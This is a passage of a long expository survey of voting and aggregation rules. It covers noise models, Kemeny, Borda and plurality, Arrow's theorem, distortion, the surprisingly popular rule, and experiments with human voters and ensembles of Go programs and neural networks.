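| Averaging the scores | 88% |
| Multiplying the scores | 89% |
| Counting above-average scores as approvals | 92% |
| Embedded Voting | 95% |
| Best weights, given the true correlations | 95% |

Averaging all 24 programs was little better than using one of them. The error in the average score has a standard deviation of 0.84 in this set-up. Treating the twenty as one voter, with the same weight as each of the other four, would reduce it to 0.45. Counting approvals did better than averaging, probably because, as with capping, a large shared error in favour of one option counts for no more than a small one.

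Embedded Voting is Delemazure and colleagues' own rule. If the groups of copies were known, it would add up the scores within each group and multiply the groups' totals. Doubling the size of a group would then double every option's result and leave the winner unchanged. In practice, the rule infers the groups from how similar the programs' scores are across the options, so it needs no correct answers, but it does need enough options. With only two options, it scored 75%, while a version that had also seen the programs' scores on 1,000 earlier options scored 86%. Another label-free rule, which estimated the correlations directly from the 20 options, scored 80%, worse than one program alone.

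The simulation also left out differences in accuracy between voters, which make the problem harder. As with votes, identical scores do not show whether two voters are copies of each other or are both right.

A group can let unsure voters abstain instead of lowering their weight. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proves a jury theorem for independent voters on two-option questions. The voters first answer practice questions with feedback. Each then votes on the final question only if its estimated probability of being better than chance exceeds a threshold. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right, provided that the average accuracy of all its members stays above one half by a fixed margin and that every competent voter's chance of voting stays above a fixed positive minimum.

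In Karge's simulations, half the voters were right 75% of the time and the other half 35%, and each voter answered 19 practice questions. With a threshold of 50% and no prior opinion of their own ability, voters take part if they got at least ten right. About 99% of the good voters and 9% of the bad ones take part, which raises the majority's accuracy in a group of 50 from about 73% to about 99%. A very strict threshold lowers accuracy because good voters abstain too. The theorem guarantees an accuracy of only 17% for these 50 voters, far below what they achieve in the simulation.

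The practice questions are an answer key, even though each voter sees only its own results. Without them, voters can use only their own confidence to decide whether to abstain. The three voters who either know or guess would still reach 96.8% accuracy if the guessers abstained. But in the other example, if everyone below 75% confidence abstained, only the voter who always says "yes" would be left.

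### Nine ballots and three ranked rules

A ranking contains no measure of confidence, but it shows what a voter thinks of every option and not just the favourite. Suppose nine voters rank three options:

- Four rank them A, B, C.
- Three rank them B, C, A.
- Two rank them C, B, A.

Plurality picks A, with four first places against three for B and two for C. But five of the nine voters put A last, so A loses head-to-head contests with both B and C by 5 to 4. B beats C by 7 to 2.

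The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. A gets 8 points, B 12 and C 7, so B wins. Copeland's rule gives an option a point for each head-to-head contest it wins and subtracts one for each it loses, so B scores 2, C scores 0 and A scores −2. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the largest number of the voters' pairwise judgements. Here that ranking is B, C, A, which agrees with 7 + 5 + 5 = 17 of the 27 judgements, so B wins again.

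Plurality and Borda can even rank the options in opposite orders. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with 21 voters and three options.

### Which rule finds the best option

B isn't necessarily correct just because three rules choose it. If one option is best, the ballots are evidence of which one, and how to interpret them depends on how voters make mistakes. A noise model describes those mistakes by giving the probability of each ballot under each possible truth. The maximum-likelihood rule for a noise model picks the truth that makes the observed ballots most probable.

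Young attributes this approach to Condorcet, who assumed that there is a correct ranking and that a voter judges any two options correctly with a fixed probability p above one half, independently for every pair. If a ranking agrees with s of the N pairwise judgements, the probability of those judgements is proportional to

p^s · (1 − p)^(N − s).

This is largest for the ranking with the most agreement, so the maximum-likelihood rule is Kemeny's. The rule also produces a ranking when the head-to-head results contradict one another. In an example that Young takes from Condorcet, 33 of 60 voters prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a. The ranking b, c, a agrees with 104 judgements and a, b, c with 100, so b, c, a is more likely to be correct. In such cases with three options, the rule amounts to discarding the narrowest of the three victories.

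Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, ask whether a given voting rule is justified by any noise model in which votes are independent and all follow the same distribution. They construct such a model for every rule that awards points by rank, including plurality and Borda. In this model, a ballot that gives the best option x points has a probability proportional to 2^x. Multiplying across ballots gives a probability proportional to 2 raised to that option's total score, so the option with the most points is the most likely to be the best.

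For plurality with three options, this means that voters put the best option first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. For Borda the figures are 57%, 29% and 14%. If the options are equally likely beforehand, or for Condorcet's model the six rankings are, the same nine ballots support different conclusions:

| Noise model | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality's: 50%, 25%, 25% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
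| Borda's: 57%, 29%, 14% | 6% | 91% | 3% |
| Condorcet's, with p = 0.6 | 21% | 70% | 9% |

Under the first model, the order of the lower places is meaningless, and a rule that uses it adds noise. This model could fit voters who either recognise the right answer or don't, and who fill in the rest of the ballot carelessly. Under the other two models, a voter who misses the best option still tends to rank it high, so plurality ignores useful information. Whether a ranked rule is better than plurality therefore depends on the kind of mistakes voters make. Without an answer key, a group has to assume a noise model or take one from experiments with similar voters.

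*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) gives a more general condition for plurality when each ballot names only a favourite: voters are more likely to choose the correct option than any other, and equally likely to choose each wrong option. List and Goodin's theorem does not require the wrong options to be equally likely. Under this weaker condition, plurality still converges on the correct option as the group grows, but another rule may need fewer voters to find it.

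Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that some rules are not maximum-likelihood rules for any such noise. If two separate groups of ballots each make the same option the most likely, putting them together must do so too, because the probabilities multiply. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, fails this test as a way to choose a winner:

| Ranking | First group | Second group |
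|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 3 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 6 |

In the first group, c is eliminated, its three votes pass to a, and a beats b by 7 to 6. The second group is the same with b and c swapped, so a also wins there. In the combined vote, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first. Copeland's rule fails a similar test. It may still do reasonably well under many kinds of noise, but for any particular independent noise, some other rule is at least as good.

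### Weak voters and the majority's favourite

Even under Condorcet's own noise model, the option that beats every other head to head is not always the most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. For example, in an 81-voter election that Condorcet used to argue against Borda, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Paul wins the Borda count by 109 points to Peter's 101.

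When voters are weak, their opinions about Jack are useful evidence for choosing between Peter and Paul, although Condorcet objected to Borda's rule for using them. Each candidate's probability of being the best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put him first. If voters judge each pair correctly 51% of the time, Paul has a 50% chance of being the best and Peter has a 48% chance. Peter's one-vote lead over Paul means little at that accuracy, while Paul beat Jack by more than Peter did, which suggests that Paul is strong. Above an accuracy of about 51.5%, Peter is more likely than Paul to be the best. At 55%, Peter's chance is 55% and Paul's is 45%, because the votes of such reliable voters make it almost certain that Jack is last.

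So the extra information in a ranking can matter most when voters are close to guessing. However, the differences in this election are small, and the calculation assumes that every pairwise judgement is independent. Judgements in real rankings aren't independent, because a voter who puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c.

### Voters who influence one another

All these noise models assume independent voters. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) studies which rules work when voters talk to one another and nobody knows who talked to whom. In its model, every option has a true quality, and each conversation between two voters gives both of them the same noisy estimate of every option's quality. Each voter ranks the options by a weighted average of the estimates from their conversations. The rule receives only the rankings.

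If all the estimates are equally noisy, the Kemeny, Copeland and Borda rules all recover the true ranking with near certainty as the group grows, whatever the network looks like, provided that voters with many conversations do not rely too heavily on any single conversation. The proof divides the voters into two kinds. Those with few conversations share information with few others, so their errors mostly cancel. Those with many have averaged so much information that they are nearly always right.

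Borda's rule can fail when some options are harder to judge than others. In one of the paper's examples, A has a true quality of 9, B of 7 and C of 3, but the estimates of A have a standard deviation of 17, against 2 for B and 1 for C. A voter whose ranking rests on one conversation puts A above B 55% of the time, A above C 64% of the time, and B above C 96% of the time. This gives A an expected Borda score of 1.18 and B a score of 1.42, so a large group wrongly picks B. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules still pick A, because a majority prefers the better option in every pair.

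Plurality picks A here too, since A is first on slightly more than half the ballots. Procaccia and colleagues also give an example where plurality fails, but only in ordering the losers, which doesn't matter to a group that wants a single answer. Nearly everyone correctly ranks the options A, B, C, so B has no first-place votes. If one poorly connected voter puts C first, plurality ranks C above B.

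The result holds only when the noise is in the conversations. If people instead start with their own opinions and then copy one central person, they all repeat that person's mistakes, and no reasonable rule that treats voters alike can correct those mistakes. Someone who knew the network could do better by using only the central person's final vote, because that person has heard from everyone.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

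Suppose now that the ballots express preferences and there is no correct option. Three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. In Condorcet's noise model, a cycle means that some judgements are wrong, and the group can look for the most likely mistake. If the rankings are preferences, nobody has made a mistake, and every option loses to another by two votes to one.

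Arrow's theorem, from 1950, shows that the difficulty is not limited to majority contests. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how voters order those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the group's.

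The proof is easy in the special case where there are three voters and the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike. By the second condition, a two-to-one split must then have the same effect for every pair. If the larger side wins, the three ballots above produce a cycle, and if the smaller side wins, they produce the reverse cycle. If every such split gives a tie, suppose two voters rank the options A, B, C and the third ranks them B, C, A. The group is then tied between A and B and between A and C, which is inconsistent with ranking B above C, as everyone does. Arrow's proof reaches the same conclusion from the much weaker requirement that there is no dictator.

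Plurality and Borda give a consistent order but violate the second condition. If the two voters in the nine-ballot example who ranked C, B, A changed to B, C, A, the plurality winner would change from A to B, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Condorcet made the same objection to Borda's rule in his complaint about Jack. Young shows that Kemeny's rule satisfies a slightly weaker version of the condition.

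### Distortion

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect rule but doesn't show how bad the available ones are. Distortion measures this when the goal is to maximize the voters' total welfare. It compares the best option's total welfare with the winner's, in the worst case that fits the ballots. Votes don't record how strongly people feel, so a rule that uses only votes can't always choose the option with the highest welfare.

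One version gives each voter one unit of utility to divide among the m options. The plurality winner is the favourite of at least n/m of the n voters, and each of them must give it at least 1/m, so its welfare is at least n/m². No option's welfare can exceed n, so plurality's distortion is at most m². According to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), no deterministic rule has distortion that grows more slowly than m², even if it uses the full rankings. Randomized rules can do better, and *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives their best possible growth as √m.

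Another version, metric distortion, places voters and options in a space and measures dissatisfaction by distance. The best option is the one with the lowest average distance from the voters. Suppose a share f of the voters prefers the winner to the best option, and the two options are a distance D apart. Each of those voters is at least D/2 from the best option, so its average distance from all voters is at least f·D/2. Those voters are no farther from the winner than from the best option, and the other voters are at most D farther. The winner's average distance is therefore at most 2/f − 1 times the best option's. With m options, a plurality winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the voters, which gives a limit of 2m − 1, or 19 with ten options. Plurality reaches this limit if the winner has only 1/m of the votes and its supporters are halfway between it and a point where all the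 other options and voters are.

The two versions disagree about the nine ballots:

| | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities that add up to 1: best option's welfare divided by winner's | up to 4 | up to 5 |
| Distances: winner's cost divided by lowest cost | up to 3.5 | up to 2.6 |

B scores poorly on utility if A's four supporters care only about A, while B's three supporters hardly care who wins. The distance model rules this out for people who are close to B, so it favours the option that most voters prefer. Even when there is no correct answer to find, the choice between plurality and a ranked rule depends on assumptions about the voters that can't be checked from the ballots.

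Researchers have nearly settled the best possible guarantees for distances:

| Rule | Metric distortion |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 |
| Copeland | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 |
| Best known rule that uses chance | 2.1248 |
| Limit that no rule can beat | 2.1126 |

A distortion of 3 is the best that any rule can guarantee without using chance. Plurality Veto starts by giving each option one point for each first-place vote. Voters then take turns removing one point from their least favorite option that still has points, and the last option with points wins. On the nine ballots, B wins regardless of the order in which voters take their turns.

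Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, proved the figure of 2.1248, and the main ideas of their analysis came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Their rule picks the winner by a lottery that may include options most voters find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that a lottery between two well-chosen options is always enough to get below 3. The improvement they can prove for every election is tiny, and no two-option lottery can guarantee less than 7/3. The guarantee is much better when many voters share a favourite, and a suitable lottery reaches 7/3 if half the voters put the same option first.

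Noise in the votes can also improve plurality's worst case, because noisy votes carry some information about how strongly people feel. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies voters who rank an option first with probability proportional to e^(β × utility). People with a strong preference vote for their favourite fairly consistently, while the votes of people who hardly care scatter across the options. In a large electorate, plurality's distortion is at most e^(2β)/β for any number of options, or about 27 when β is 2. As β grows, votes become less noisy and this limit rises steeply.

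## Experiments with simulated and human voters

The best rule depends on how the voters make mistakes. In simulations, researchers choose the kind of mistake and compare rules on thousands of invented questions. In experiments with people, researchers measure real mistakes by asking questions whose answers they already know. The two methods sometimes give different results for how well plurality works.

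### Voters with different amounts of evidence

Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, simulate a group that has no answer key but knows how much evidence each voter has seen. Each voter sees noisy samples of each option's true quality and ranks the options by their sample averages. The voting rule receives each ranking and the number of samples behind it, but not the samples themselves.

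Suppose there are two options, and a voter has seen c(1) samples of one and c(2) of the other, all equally noisy. Pitis and Zhang derive a weight proportional to

√[c(1)·c(2)/(c(1) + c(2))].

A maximum-likelihood estimate then ranks the option with the larger total weight higher. A voter with four times as much evidence about both options gets only twice the weight, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For the same total number of samples, a voter gets more weight when they are split evenly between the options. A voter who has seen 20 samples of each option gets a weight of 3.2, but one who has seen 39 of one and 1 of the other gets 1.0.

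With more than two options, Pitis and Zhang apply this weight to each pair as if the pairs were independent. This approximation can make the second-best option win, for example when a single voter ranks three options correctly after seeing 1 sample of the best and 20 of each of the others. A second version corrects this by dividing each option's score by the total weight of the comparisons that involve it.

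They tested the rules on 100,000 simulated questions for each group size. Each question had ten options, whose true qualities had a standard deviation of 1, and each voter saw between 1 and 50 samples of each option. The samples were so noisy that the average of 25 of them still had a standard deviation of about 6. Regret is the difference in true quality between the best option and the chosen one, and choosing at random would give a regret of about 1.54.

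| Rule | 3 voters | 30 voters | 300 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Plurality with evidence weights | 1.28 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Borda | 1.21 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Pairwise rule with evidence weights | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Weighted average of the voters' own estimates | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Collecting full rankings helped much more than weighting the voters. With 300 voters, Borda's rule had 64% less regret than plurality, while the evidence weights reduced regret by only about 15% for either kind of ballot.

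The weights didn't need exact counts. When Pitis and Zhang changed every count at random by up to 50%, the pairwise rule did almost as well. When they replaced a third of the counts with random numbers, the rule kept about half its advantage over Borda's rule in the test with 300 voters. But one of their other weighted versions of plurality then had a regret of 0.43, higher than that of unweighted plurality.

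### Copies of one program and mixed teams

Pitis and Zhang's voters are unbiased and see separate samples, so their errors are independent. Programs that play the board game Go are a harder case, because their built-in heuristics are wrong about some positions and random steps in their search can lead to different moves in the same position. In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (2014), Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues model these two sources of error separately. The heuristics first produce a ranking of the moves, and all copies of a program share the mistakes in that ranking. Each copy's vote then varies randomly around it.

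For example, suppose there are two possible moves, a program's heuristics favour the better one in 70% of positions, and each vote follows the heuristics 80% of the time. A single vote is right 62% of the time. The majority vote of eleven copies is right 69.5% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise this above 70%, because voting removes only the random error. With eleven equally good programs whose heuristics err independently, the majority is right 79.6% of the time, and larger teams approach 100%.

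Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for plurality and most other well-known voting rules. A team of copies of one program keeps making mistakes in some fixed share of positions, while a mixed team's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. The result for mixed teams assumes that each program's heuristics tend to favour better moves and that different programs' heuristics err independently. It therefore resembles Condorcet's theorem, with whole programs in place of single votes.

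One experiment compared mixed teams with teams of copies, using versions of Fuego, a strong Go program, with randomly chosen settings. Each team voted on every move in 1,000 games on a small board against the original Fuego, which was stronger than any of the altered versions. With five members, both kinds of team won about 40% of their games. With 25 members, the mixed team won 57% and the team of copies won 45.9%.

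Each game used copies of a program chosen at random from the mixed team, so the test compares a mixed team with an average team of copies, not with copies of the best program. Jiang and colleagues do cite earlier work in which four to six different Go programs beat a team of copies of the strongest one. They give two reasons why the mixed team still lost 43% of its games: one bad move can lose a game, and versions of a single program may share weaknesses.

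They also compared plurality with four ranked rules, including Borda's and Copeland's. At first they ranked each program's moves by how often its search had explored them, and plurality won the most games. Then they ran each program ten times on every position and ranked its moves by how often it chose them. With these rankings and a mixed team of five, all four ranked rules did better than plurality, although only Borda's lead was clearly significant. The ranked rules needed rankings whose lower places were informative, and producing those took ten times as many runs.

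### When people rank the options

In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (2013), Mao, Procaccia and Chen asked whether people's rankings contain such information. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ten cents to rank four items. In one task, the workers ordered pictures, each with slightly more than 200 dots, from fewest dots to most. In the other, they ordered sliding-tile puzzles by the smallest number of moves needed to solve them.

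The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the gap between the numbers of dots or how far the puzzles were from their solutions. For each task, they made 40 sets of items at each of four difficulty levels and collected about 20 rankings of each set, or 3,200 rankings per task. They repeatedly drew ten workers at random and applied five rules to their rankings: plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and a statistical rule that estimates each option's quality. Maximin picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is best.

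The researchers had already tried the same rules on simulated groups of ten voters, using Condorcet's noise model and a model in which each voter perceives every option's quality with normally distributed error. In these simulations, plurality was consistently the worst at finding the best option, and Borda's rule was almost always the best or close to it. With real workers, Borda's rule was consistently among the worst at finding the best option, and plurality never came last. When the goal was to recover the full ranking of options, plurality did badly with both simulated and real voters.

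The puzzle workers violated the models' assumption that all voters make the same kind of errors. Most judged the puzzles quickly by eye, but some used pencil and paper, at least one built a physical puzzle, and a few wrote programs that calculated the exact answer. Puzzles close to their solution may also be easier to judge than those further away, which would make first places more reliable than lower ones and favour plurality.

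The results for the dots are harder to explain, because the workers seemed to use similar methods and extra effort made little difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the standard noise models don't reliably predict how well voting rules work with people. For a group that wants only one answer, this weakens the case for ranked ballots, which also take more work to fill in.

### Majorities that are wrong

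*The dark side of the vote* (Morton, Piovesan and Tyran, 2019) deliberately included questions that tempt most people towards a particular wrong answer, unlike dots and puzzles, which are only difficult. In the experiment, 291 students at the University of Copenhagen answered 30 quiz questions with two options each. The researchers put voters into new random groups of five for each question and paid every member for each correct majority decision.

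The researchers measured the difficulty of the questions in a separate session, where 25 students answered alone. At least 60% of them were right on each of the 15 "easy" questions, between 40% and 60% on each of the 7 "hard" ones, and at most 40% on each of the 8 "misleading" ones. The researchers then compared three versions of the experiment. In the first, voters received no information about other people's answers. In the second, they gave an initial answer, saw how earlier participants had voted, and could then change it. In the third, they saw what percentage of earlier participants had been right, but not which option those participants had chosen.

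| | Easy | Hard | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes, no information | 76% | 50% | 36% |
| Majorities, no information | 87% | 53% | 28% |
| Majorities after seeing earlier votes | 97% | 41% | 8% |
| Majorities after seeing earlier success rates | 90% | 50% | 29% |

Voting helped on easy questions and hurt on misleading ones, as the jury theorems predict, although the drop in accuracy on misleading questions, from 36% to 28%, was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Five independent voters with 36% accuracy would produce a correct majority 25% of the time, close to the observed 28%.

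Seeing earlier votes made both effects stronger. After controlling for differences between participants, Morton and colleagues found that it also made people more certain of their answers to misleading questions. A voter who sees that most others agree has no obvious reason to suspect that they are all making the same mistake.

With the success rates, individual accuracy on the misleading questions rose only to 40%, and the majorities hardly improved. The rates should have helped more. If only 36% of earlier voters chose correctly on a two-option question, a new voter who reasons the same way should switch to the other option. If everyone had done this on the misleading questions, about 64% of votes would have been right, and majorities of five independent voters would have been right about 75% of the time.

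Morton and colleagues suggest that the inference was too hard. A voter has to recognise that most people were misled, that they themselves are probably like most people, and that their own answer is therefore probably wrong. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since the students who answered alone thought on average that they had got 67% of the questions right, but had got 60%.

A voting rule could have used the success rates without relying on the voters to make this inference. Reversing the majority decision on every misleading question would have made 72% of those decisions correct. But calculating a success rate requires an answer key, so a group without one could not have known when to reverse the majority.

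### Confidence in 1,200 claims

A group could instead use the voters' confidence, if people are more confident when they are right. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, tested this on a large scale. They asked 376 people in the United States to judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. For each claim, participants had 20 seconds to click on a scale from 0% to 100% to show how likely it was to be true. The researchers then combined different numbers of these ratings and compared the results with the correct answers. With 100 ratings per claim, the approximate accuracies were:

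| Rule | Accuracy | Correct answers used |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 62% | none |
| Majority rule | 70% | none |
| Averaging probabilities | 75% | none |
| Averaging log-odds | 77% | none |
| Averaging log-odds after correcting each person's calibration | 82% | 600 claims |
| Label-free model of each person's ratings | 83% | none |

If the participants' errors had been independent, a majority of 101 people with 62% accuracy would have been right 99% of the time. It was actually right 70% of the time, so many people must have been wrong about the same claims. The majority's accuracy also stopped improving after about ten ratings.

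Confidence was useful even though the participants were overconfident on average. With at least five ratings per claim, averaging probabilities was significantly better than majority rule, and averaging log-odds (geometric averaging) was better still. Correcting everyone's ratings for the group's overall overconfidence made no difference, because dividing everyone's log-odds by the same number never changes which side has the larger total. Correcting each person's ratings separately did help, because it reduced the influence of people whose confidence had little relation to their accuracy.

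The label-free model works like Dawid and Skene's method but uses probabilities instead of votes. It divides the probability scale into five ranges and estimates how often each person's ratings fall in each range when a claim is true and when it is false. Stinson and colleagues found that it distinguished true claims from false ones better than Dawid and Skene's method did with the same ratings reduced to votes.

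This is strong evidence that a label-free rule can beat majority rule with human voters, but the method needs many ratings from each person. It also treats the voters' errors as independent, so its probabilities for the group are too extreme. Stinson and colleagues could correct this with about 100 claims whose answers they knew. Without such claims, a group could still use the model to choose an answer but could not trust its probabilities.

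In six of the experiment's seven conditions, participants learned whether each claim was true, either after judging it or at the end of a block of claims. Neither the log-odds average nor the label-free model differed significantly in accuracy between conditions, so this feedback probably doesn't explain the results.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help if people who are wrong are as confident as people who are right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, probably because they know it as a large and historic city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. In the experiment, the two sides were about equally confident, so the wrong answer still won when votes were weighted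 by confidence.

People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each voter for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The surprisingly popular rule picks the option that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

The paper illustrates the rule with an idealised version of this question and another about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Voters know how likely each answer was before any private evidence, and what share of people would vote yes if each answer were correct. They don't know which answer is correct, but they use Bayes' rule to update on their own evidence.

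| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Initial probability of "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if "yes" is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if "no" is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who vote yes | 86% | 50% |
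| Share of yes votes predicted by those who vote no | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The two questions have the same votes and confidence levels but different correct answers. Plurality, output averaging and every other rule that uses only votes and confidence must therefore treat them alike, and cannot reliably get both right. The predictions, however, differ between the questions. For Philadelphia, "yes" gets 67% of the votes, below the predicted 81%, so the rule picks "no". For Columbia, "yes" also gets 67%, but this is above the predicted 42%, so the rule picks "yes".

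The proof for two options is short. Let a be the share of people who vote yes when "yes" is correct, and b the share who vote yes when "no" is correct. Assume a is larger than b, so "yes" is more popular when it is correct than when it isn't. Each voter is unsure which answer is correct, so their prediction of the "yes" share is a weighted average of a and b and lies between them. The actual share is therefore above every prediction if "yes" is correct and below every prediction if "no" is correct. In a large enough group, this makes the rule always right, even if most people vote for the wrong answer.

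The rule also works for the earlier voters, who are right on 95% of "yes" items and 40% of "no" items. If they know these rates, their average prediction is that 81% will vote yes on a "yes" item and 74% on a "no" item. The actual yes shares are 95% and 60%, so the rule gets both right in a large group. The voters' predictions provide the cut-off that the group would otherwise have to infer from many items or an answer key.

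With more than two options, the rule gives option k the score

V(k) = f(k) × [the sum, over every option j, of g(j|k)/g(k|j)],

where f(k) is option k's share of the votes and g(j|k) is the share for option j that k's voters predict. For Philadelphia, "yes" scores 0.67 × (1 + 0.14/0.71) = 0.8 and "no" scores 0.33 × (1 + 0.71/0.14) = 2. For voters who follow Bayes' rule, this score equals the option's actual vote share divided by the share that everyone would have expected before receiving private evidence. In a large group, the correct option gets the highest score if its own voters give it a higher probability than other options' voters do.

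Real voters don't know the exact shares, but the rule tolerates some mistakes. Prelec and colleagues show that the result stays the same if people predict the votes for the case they think more likely. If everyone found the prediction too hard and answered 50%, the rule would become majority rule. Voters could also manipulate the result by predicting very few votes for the option they want to win. A payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum discourages this by paying for accurate predictions as well as surprisingly popular answers.

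### How well the rule works with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 50 questions about state capitals, 80 general-knowledge questions, 80 images of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and 90 artworks whose market price people estimated. Three groups answered the questions about capitals, and both professionals and laypeople judged the art, so counting each group separately gives 490 items. Across all of them, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority rule. On the items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority rule and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote.

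The rule made 48% fewer errors than majority rule on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. People predicted a nearly even split on most of the general-knowledge questions, so the rule seldom differed from the majority.

The artworks show how the surprisingly popular rule can correct a bias that most voters share. People who don't recognise a work tend to assume that it is cheap, because most art is. Each voter's answer includes this assumption, so a majority vote in effect counts it many times. The average professional had about a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only about 10% of the time. Because people expected most votes to be for a low price, the rule classified a work as expensive when only about 25% of the votes were for a high price.

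Prelec explains in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is "concentrated in small groups". The rule can help when those groups know their evidence is unusual, but not when everyone has the same misleading evidence, or when a few people are right only by luck and expect most others to agree with them.

### Predicting other people's rankings

Extending the rule to rankings is difficult because four options have 24 possible orders, and few people could predict how often each will occur. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* avoids this problem by comparing two options at a time and asking for simpler predictions. Voters predict either which option most others will put first or which ranking will be most common.

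The method then converts these predictions into percentages. Suppose 40% of voters rank A above B, 60% rank B above A, and everyone predicts that B above A will be the more common order. In the paper's example, the method treats the first group as predicting that 35% of voters will put A above B, and the second as predicting 40%. The average prediction is 38%. The actual share is 40%, so A above B is surprisingly popular, and the method picks it although most voters disagree. If the second group's figure were 45%, the average prediction would be 41% and the method would pick B above A.

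The choice of these percentages can therefore decide the result. The researchers chose two settings for each kind of ballot by minimising errors on 15 questions with known answers. Their published averages cover all 60 questions, apparently including those 15. A group without any answer key would have to take the settings from earlier experiments.

In one experiment, 720 workers answered questions about how to rank four countries by population, films by box-office earnings or paintings by auction price. Individual votes and predictions were about as inaccurate as random guesses, but the method did much better by combining them. When people ranked the options and predicted the most common ranking, the method found the best option more often than six standard rules, including plurality, Borda and Copeland, although it had only a third as many ballots. This advantage held for countries and films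 but not for paintings. Asking for a favourite and a predicted ranking also worked better than asking for a ranking and a predicted favourite, so what people know about others' opinions can be more useful than more detail about their own.

### Invented errors and known answers

Simulations can show how much data a human experiment needs. In a simulation by Prelec and colleagues, individual voters were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large groups. But an experiment with 50 questions and 30 voters would have found a statistically significant advantage for that rule over majority rule only 40% of the time. A small experiment that finds no difference between two rules is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

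A simulation's results depend on its noise model. Pitis and Zhang trained a neural network to combine rankings, using simulated questions with very noisy evidence. On new questions with the same amount of noise, the network beat every other rule that used rankings. When they reduced the noise, it did slightly worse than Borda's rule in groups of three, although Borda's rule needs no training. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that switching from simulated to human voters can matter even more, because it can change which rule is better.

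Experiments with people don't have to assume a noise model, but their results depend on which questions the researchers choose. In Morton and colleagues' experiment, voting raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on easy questions and lowered it by 8 on misleading ones. Because there were almost twice as many easy questions as misleading ones, accuracy across all 30 questions rose from 59% to 63%. On a quiz with only these two kinds, voting would reduce accuracy if more than about 58% of the questions were misleading. A group that doesn't know the answers can't easily tell how many of its questions are misleading.

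Experiments with people also leave out questions whose answers nobody can check. Prelec and colleagues suggest using their rule for some of these, such as legal and historical disputes and questions about what would have happened under a different policy. The rule worked on state capitals because some voters knew the right answer and also knew that most people didn't. There may be no such voters on a question that nobody has yet answered.

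## Experiments with small neural networks

Small neural networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train thousands of them, make them weak or biased on purpose, and check every answer. All the networks and other classifiers in these experiments learned from labelled examples, but only some of the combining rules use labels again to set the voters' weights. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2005 to 2022, when typical networks were far smaller than today's.

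### Fourteen rules on ten tasks

An early comparison, *Combination Methods for Ensembles of Multilayer Feedforward* (Torres-Sospedra, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, 2005), tested fourteen rules on ten tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data sets. It used groups of 3, 9, 20 and 40 networks and repeated the whole experiment ten times with different divisions of the data. The networks in each group learned from the same examples but started from different random settings.

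The table gives the percentage of a single network's errors that each rule removed, averaged over the ten tasks. A negative number means the group did worse than one network.

| Rule | Labels used for weights | 3 networks | 9 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
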